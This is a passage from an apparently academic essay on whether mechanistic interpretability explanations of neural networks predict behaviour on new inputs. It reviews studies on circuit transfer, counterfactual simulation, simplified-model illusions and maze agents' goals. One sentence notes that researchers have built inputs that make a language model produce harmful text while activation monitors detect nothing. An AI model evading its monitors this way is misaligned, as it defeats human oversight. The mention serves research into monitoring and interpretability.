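Comparing circuits can still help predict how well a network will do on new data. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored 48 image classifiers on how similar their circuits for each class stayed across image styles, and how distinct the circuits for different classes remained. Ranking the classifiers by this score correlated at 0.88 with ranking them by accuracy on a style left out of training. A standard measure that compares activations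 instead of circuits reached 0.58. Image style is a background condition here, so the study links a wider domain of invariance to better performance. The score helps people choose between classifiers, but it does not describe what any one circuit will do with a particular image.

### Can a network always do it another way?

Sceptics about circuits also make a more general argument from multiple realizability, an idea in the philosophy of mind. Something is multiply realizable if different underlying arrangements can produce it, as pain might occur in creatures with very different nervous systems. The behaviour of neural networks seems to be multiply realizable too. Later layers can compensate for an ablated one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Researchers have also constructed inputs that make a language model produce harmful text while monitors reading its activations detect nothing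 harmful. The sceptics conclude that if a network can produce the same behaviour in many ways, finding one of them tells us little about what the network will do on other inputs.

Researchers find many different circuits for one task, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that a model uses different mechanisms for that task. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the circuit-finding method may be unstable, or that many subsets of the same network may reproduce its behaviour equally well. Their results directly support both explanations. The results are also compatible with the network having several independent routes to the answer, but do not show that it does. The failures of transfer that Rai and colleagues found are better evidence of different mechanisms.

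Multiple realizability also need not prevent prediction. The gas law holds for many different arrangements of molecules, which is one reason Woodward would count it as invariant. Similarly, if every route through a network copies the sixth word, "the model copies the word that followed last time" can hold whichever route it uses. But this generalization is about inputs and outputs, so researchers could have tested it without finding a circuit. Knowing which route the network took becomes less useful as the routes become more interchangeable.

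Knowing which mechanism a model uses matters more when different mechanisms fail on different inputs, as seems to happen when Qwen2.5-7B looks up the first and eighth objects in a list. The sceptics are right here that a circuit found on one kind of question may not explain another. But the copying circuits mostly did carry over, so it would be wrong to conclude that circuits never do. In these studies, researchers learned which changes a circuit would keep working under by trying them, as Woodward would have expected.

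## Do internal explanations predict behaviour on new inputs better than behavioural evidence?

An internal explanation with unknown limits could still be useful if it let people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs better than they can from the network's outputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They changed the wording or format of questions for a language model, then tested several ways of telling which of the model's answers were right.

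### Five tasks and ten changes

They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. For each of five tasks, they started with prompts that the model handled fairly well and changed them in two ways:

- **Indirect object identification:** the model had to give the name that occurs only once. The researchers replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, or rephrased the question.
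- **PriceTag:** the model had to decide whether a price fell between two others. The researchers changed the currency symbol or added typing errors.
- **RAVEL:** the model had to name the country a city is in. The researchers translated the prompt, or took all the example cities in it from one country.
- **MMLU:** the model had to answer multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers replaced A, B, C and D with "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A".
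- **UnlearnHP:** the researchers told the model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter, then asked which book a passage came from. They made the passages longer or rephrased the request.

These changes lowered the model's accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

Each method scored every answer by how likely it was to be right. Huang and colleagues compared the methods by AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect method gives 1.

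The behavioural method used the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its answer. A second method used an ordinary probe, trained on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe used the model's internals but no information about what causes the answer.

Huang and colleagues proposed two further methods, counterfactual simulation and value probing. Both start from a high-level causal model and the activations that encode its variables. Earlier researchers had proposed and tested the causal model, and Huang and colleagues found the activations by distributed alignment search.

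### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

In the high-level causal model for indirect object identification, one variable records whether the right name is the first or the second of the two. Huang and colleagues located this variable using ordinary sentences that the model had answered correctly. They could then score an answer to a new sentence like this:

1. Run the model on "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Li Bai decided to give a book to". Suppose it answers "Du Fu", the second name.
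2. Store the activations that are supposed to encode "second".
3. Run the model on a familiar sentence that it gets right, such as "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to". It would normally answer "Mary", the first name.
4. Repeat that run with the stored activations copied in. If they do encode "second", the model should now answer "John".
5. Do the same with other familiar sentences. The score is the proportion of them in which the model gives the expected name.

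If V is the value of the position variable, Y the answer and B everything else in the model's activations, the procedure estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

where E_B means the average over different values of B. Huang and colleagues call B the background variables. The procedure therefore comes close to a test of invariance in Woodward's sense. It takes the value that V has on the new sentence and checks whether V still controls the answer in the expected way against many different backgrounds.

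The stored activations for a new sentence may not clearly encode either position. The edited runs will then give mixed answers and the score will be low. But the method can miss a mistake if the model clearly encodes the wrong position, because the edited runs will then agree with its wrong answer.

Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a classifier to identify which position the same activations encode, and use the classifier's confidence as the score.

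### The results

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives results for seven of the settings, using the best of the four versions of confidence that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
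| Currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Translated city prompt | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Example cities from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Extra exam option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Rephrased Harry Potter request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe did especially badly on the rephrased indirect object question. Its AUC-ROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

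The city task also shows that counterfactual simulation held up better than confidence when a change was more disruptive. When the example cities were all in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and one version of confidence scored 0.933 to counterfactual simulation's 0.932. When they were all in Suriname, the model was right only 72% of the time, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

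Internal methods had less of an advantage on the original prompts. For the exam questions, confidence was the best method, scoring 0.810 compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and share only their multiple-choice format. The high-level causal model describes how the model picks an option, but not how it does algebra or reasons about international law. On the original prompts for PriceTag and the Harry Potter task, an ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation.

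### What this comparison can show

Huang and colleagues chose changes that left the task the same. A pound sign doesn't affect whether 8 is between 5 and 10, so the currency is a background condition. They also kept only prompts on which at least 90% of the model's responses were valid attempts at the task. The results are therefore evidence about familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms, not about requests that the high-level causal model doesn't describe.

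The methods also predict only whether an answer is right. If counterfactual simulation gives a low score to an answer about a city, the model has probably named the wrong country, but the score doesn't show which wrong country it will name for other cities. Researchers must run the model on the new input before they can score the answer, so the method doesn't avoid the extrapolator's circle.

Such a check can still be useful, as the two-unit network from earlier shows. Suppose researchers believe that y = x and enter 15. The network outputs 5. They copy unit A's value, 15, into a run on the input 8, and the output is 15. This doesn't match the original 5, so they learn that their explanation fails on this input. They could not have used the check to forecast the 5, but it could stop them from relying on "y = x" here. Similarly, a developer could use counterfactual simulation to hold back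 a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

Confidence is also only one kind of behavioural evidence. Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with a rule inferred from the model's past mistakes, such as "it does worse when the prompt contains typos". A rule like this would be less precise, but people could apply it before running the model.

### A second test, on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on code and got mixed results. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers trained predictors to tell which of these verdicts were right, using programs in one programming language, and tested them on programs in another.

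For Qwen3-Coder, the AUC-ROC of value probing fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 when the language changed, and that of counterfactual simulation from 0.759 to 0.728. The AUC-ROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668, and that of confidence stayed at about 0.64. For gpt-oss, however, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal method.

Transfer to a new kind of problem was harder. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on programming-contest problems and tested them on practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder, while confidence scored 0.552. Even when only the language changed, the causal methods helped mostly by identifying problems that the model judged unreliably, and were much worse at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones on the same problem.

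The choice of activations mattered more than the intervention. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing, which only reads the located activations, worked as well as copying them into other runs, while randomly chosen sets of activations of the same size did much worse. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the located activations changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but those activations predicted whether the verdict was right hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues had found that activations which passed more of these swap tests were generally better predictors, but that this no longer held when nearly all the swaps succeeded.

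Other recent work also suggests that internal evidence helps more in some circumstances than in others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that internal probes beat output-based measures on questions about common misconceptions but tied with them on standard questions. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) tests how large an internal change an answer can withstand. On average, right answers withstood larger changes than wrong ones in every model and dataset tested.

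### Simplified models that stopped matching

The best-known negative result comes from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). Researchers often simplify a component's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few dimensions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues tested this step by putting the simplified component back into the network and checking whether the outputs stayed the same.

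In one experiment, small transformers were trained to predict closing brackets in 200,000 strings of properly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. After "( [", for instance, the next closing bracket must be "]", because the square bracket opened last. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used this to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

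The original model was perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting than it had seen in training. Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements, but on new arrangements it often made mistakes where the original was right. Even with eight dimensions, it did badly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

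Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues erred in the other direction. They changed the second layer so that it gave all its attention to the bracket with the highest score. This version closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. At those depths, the original seems to spread some of its attention over other brackets, which can lead to a wrong answer even when the right bracket gets the most attention. The simplification removed this source of error, so someone who relied on it would have expected the model to do better than it did.

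Friedman and colleagues chose the few dimensions using strings from the training data. These dimensions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for harder strings. A distinction can account for very little of the variation in familiar data and still determine the model's answer on new data. Including deeper strings when choosing the dimensions might have made the simplification more faithful, but someone predicting behaviour on new inputs doesn't have those inputs yet.

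A similar problem appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of computer programs. For models trained on Java, the original and simplified versions agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to have been an induction head, reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

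Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the eye. Scientists once studied the retina mainly with simple bars and grids. When they used more natural images, they found that some cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, which nobody could have learned from the simpler images.

These experiments simplified one component at a time in fairly small models, so they don't show how often explanations of whole circuits go wrong. But a similar mismatch later appeared with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which did better in isolation than the full model because of an effect called S2 hacking.

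### Forecasts from familiar inputs alone

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real forecast in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using models' activations on familiar inputs to predict how the models would treat new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after its partner. The string ")(" is valid under the first rule but not the second, and the researchers kept all such strings out of the training data.

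Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their answers on those strings barely indicated which rule each one followed. On the new strings, most models consistently followed one rule or the other. A few followed neither and classified a string as valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this third rule on familiar strings, because it would have caused many mistakes. Whatever produced this behaviour had no visible effect until the inputs changed, like unit B in the two-unit network.

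Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule, which are positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. Checking for these heads helped predict whether a model would follow the rule even when the researchers already knew its number of layers and other training settings.

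Surprisingly, ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, although their presence predicted that the model would follow it. A second experiment used 79 models that turned statements into questions. A similar attention pattern also predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablation didn't change the model's behaviour on new sentences.

In Woodward's terms, such a head is more like a barometer than a cause. It reliably indicates how the model will behave, at least among models trained in similar ways, but not because it produces that behaviour. Li and colleagues accept this and regard prediction as a goal in its own right. Their result shows that internal evidence can predict behaviour better than behavioural evidence can, even without a correct causal explanation. Forecasting this way requires many similar models, since the correlation might not hold for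 a model trained differently.

### What will an agent pursue?

Developers of an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, may care more about its goal than about any single action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to much the same behaviour. When other researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

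Mini and colleagues first tried to predict this choice from behaviour. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork, and fitted a statistical rule to most of them. The rule used the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. It correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of the mazes they had held back. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%.

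They also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test these, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

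Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value could also redirect the mouse, which often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But this did not work for every location, and it was less effective for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

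Mini and colleagues used the channels to predict the effects of edits, but not to predict what the unedited network would do in a new maze, as the behavioural rule did. Their results therefore can't show which approach would have been more accurate in new mazes. The channels may also show only where the cheese is, not whether the mouse will go there. After an edit, the mouse sometimes ignored the new location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

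The behavioural rule had its own weaknesses. Peli Grietzer examined the same statistics in more detail in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Several of the distances were strongly correlated, so it was hard to tell which ones influenced the mouse. Removing the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese from the rule did not change its accuracy in a second batch of mazes. Grietzer was more confident that the number of steps influenced the mouse, partly because of experiments with hand-edited mazes. Lengthening the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. This is causal evidence, although the researchers needed to change only the maze to get it.

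*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that these results take the agent's goal as given, although behaviour during training may fit more than one goal, as with the cheese and the corner.

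Training history can help with this problem. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then tested which object each agent chose from pairs it had not met together in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on a second target continued to value features of the first. Brown and Young predicted these preferences quite accurately by simulating how a few variables would change during training, without looking inside the networks. The method also worked for new types of training sequence, but it needs a record of the training and has so far been tried only on simple mazes.

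Internal evidence may be more useful for agents that plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers found plans in the agent's activations that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and changing those plans changed its behaviour. They still had to run the network, but activations from the first few steps could reveal what such an agent will do many steps later.

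Internals can also help explain a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves around a grid. The model may fail to reach its target because it isn't trying to, or because it has the layout wrong. To distinguish these cases, the researchers decoded the model's internal map and checked whether its moves made sense on that map. The distinction affects what we should predict, because an agent with a mistaken map might succeed once someone corrects the map.

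### Reconciling the results

The positive and negative results are compatible because Huang and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues used explanations differently. Huang and colleagues used counterfactual simulation, in which the full network processes the new input and the researchers check whether one known variable still plays the same causal role. Friedman and colleagues replaced a component with a simplified version. Someone who predicts behaviour from a circuit diagram without running the network relies on a simplification in the same way.

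Counterfactual simulation works because the explanation tends to hold when the model answers correctly and to break down when it answers incorrectly. If the position variable had been equally clear and had controlled the answer equally well on every sentence, right and wrong answers would have had the same score. Huang and colleagues therefore found a way to detect that an input lies outside an explanation's domain of invariance, but this does not show that the domain is wide.

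Internal evidence had the clearest advantage when behaviour on familiar inputs fitted two rules equally well, as with the bracket classifiers, or when a change of format made the model's confidence misleading. It helped less when researchers understood only part of the mechanism, as with the exam questions, and was unreliable when the kind of problem changed, as with the programs. For the maze network, researchers in these studies tested only one way to forecast the unedited mouse's choices, a simple behavioural rule.

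*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that when two interpretations of a model both pass the usual tests, researchers should choose between them by testing their predictions about off-distribution inputs. This test would have exposed the simplified bracket models. But the heads that worked against the nesting rule show that a successful prediction doesn't establish a cause.
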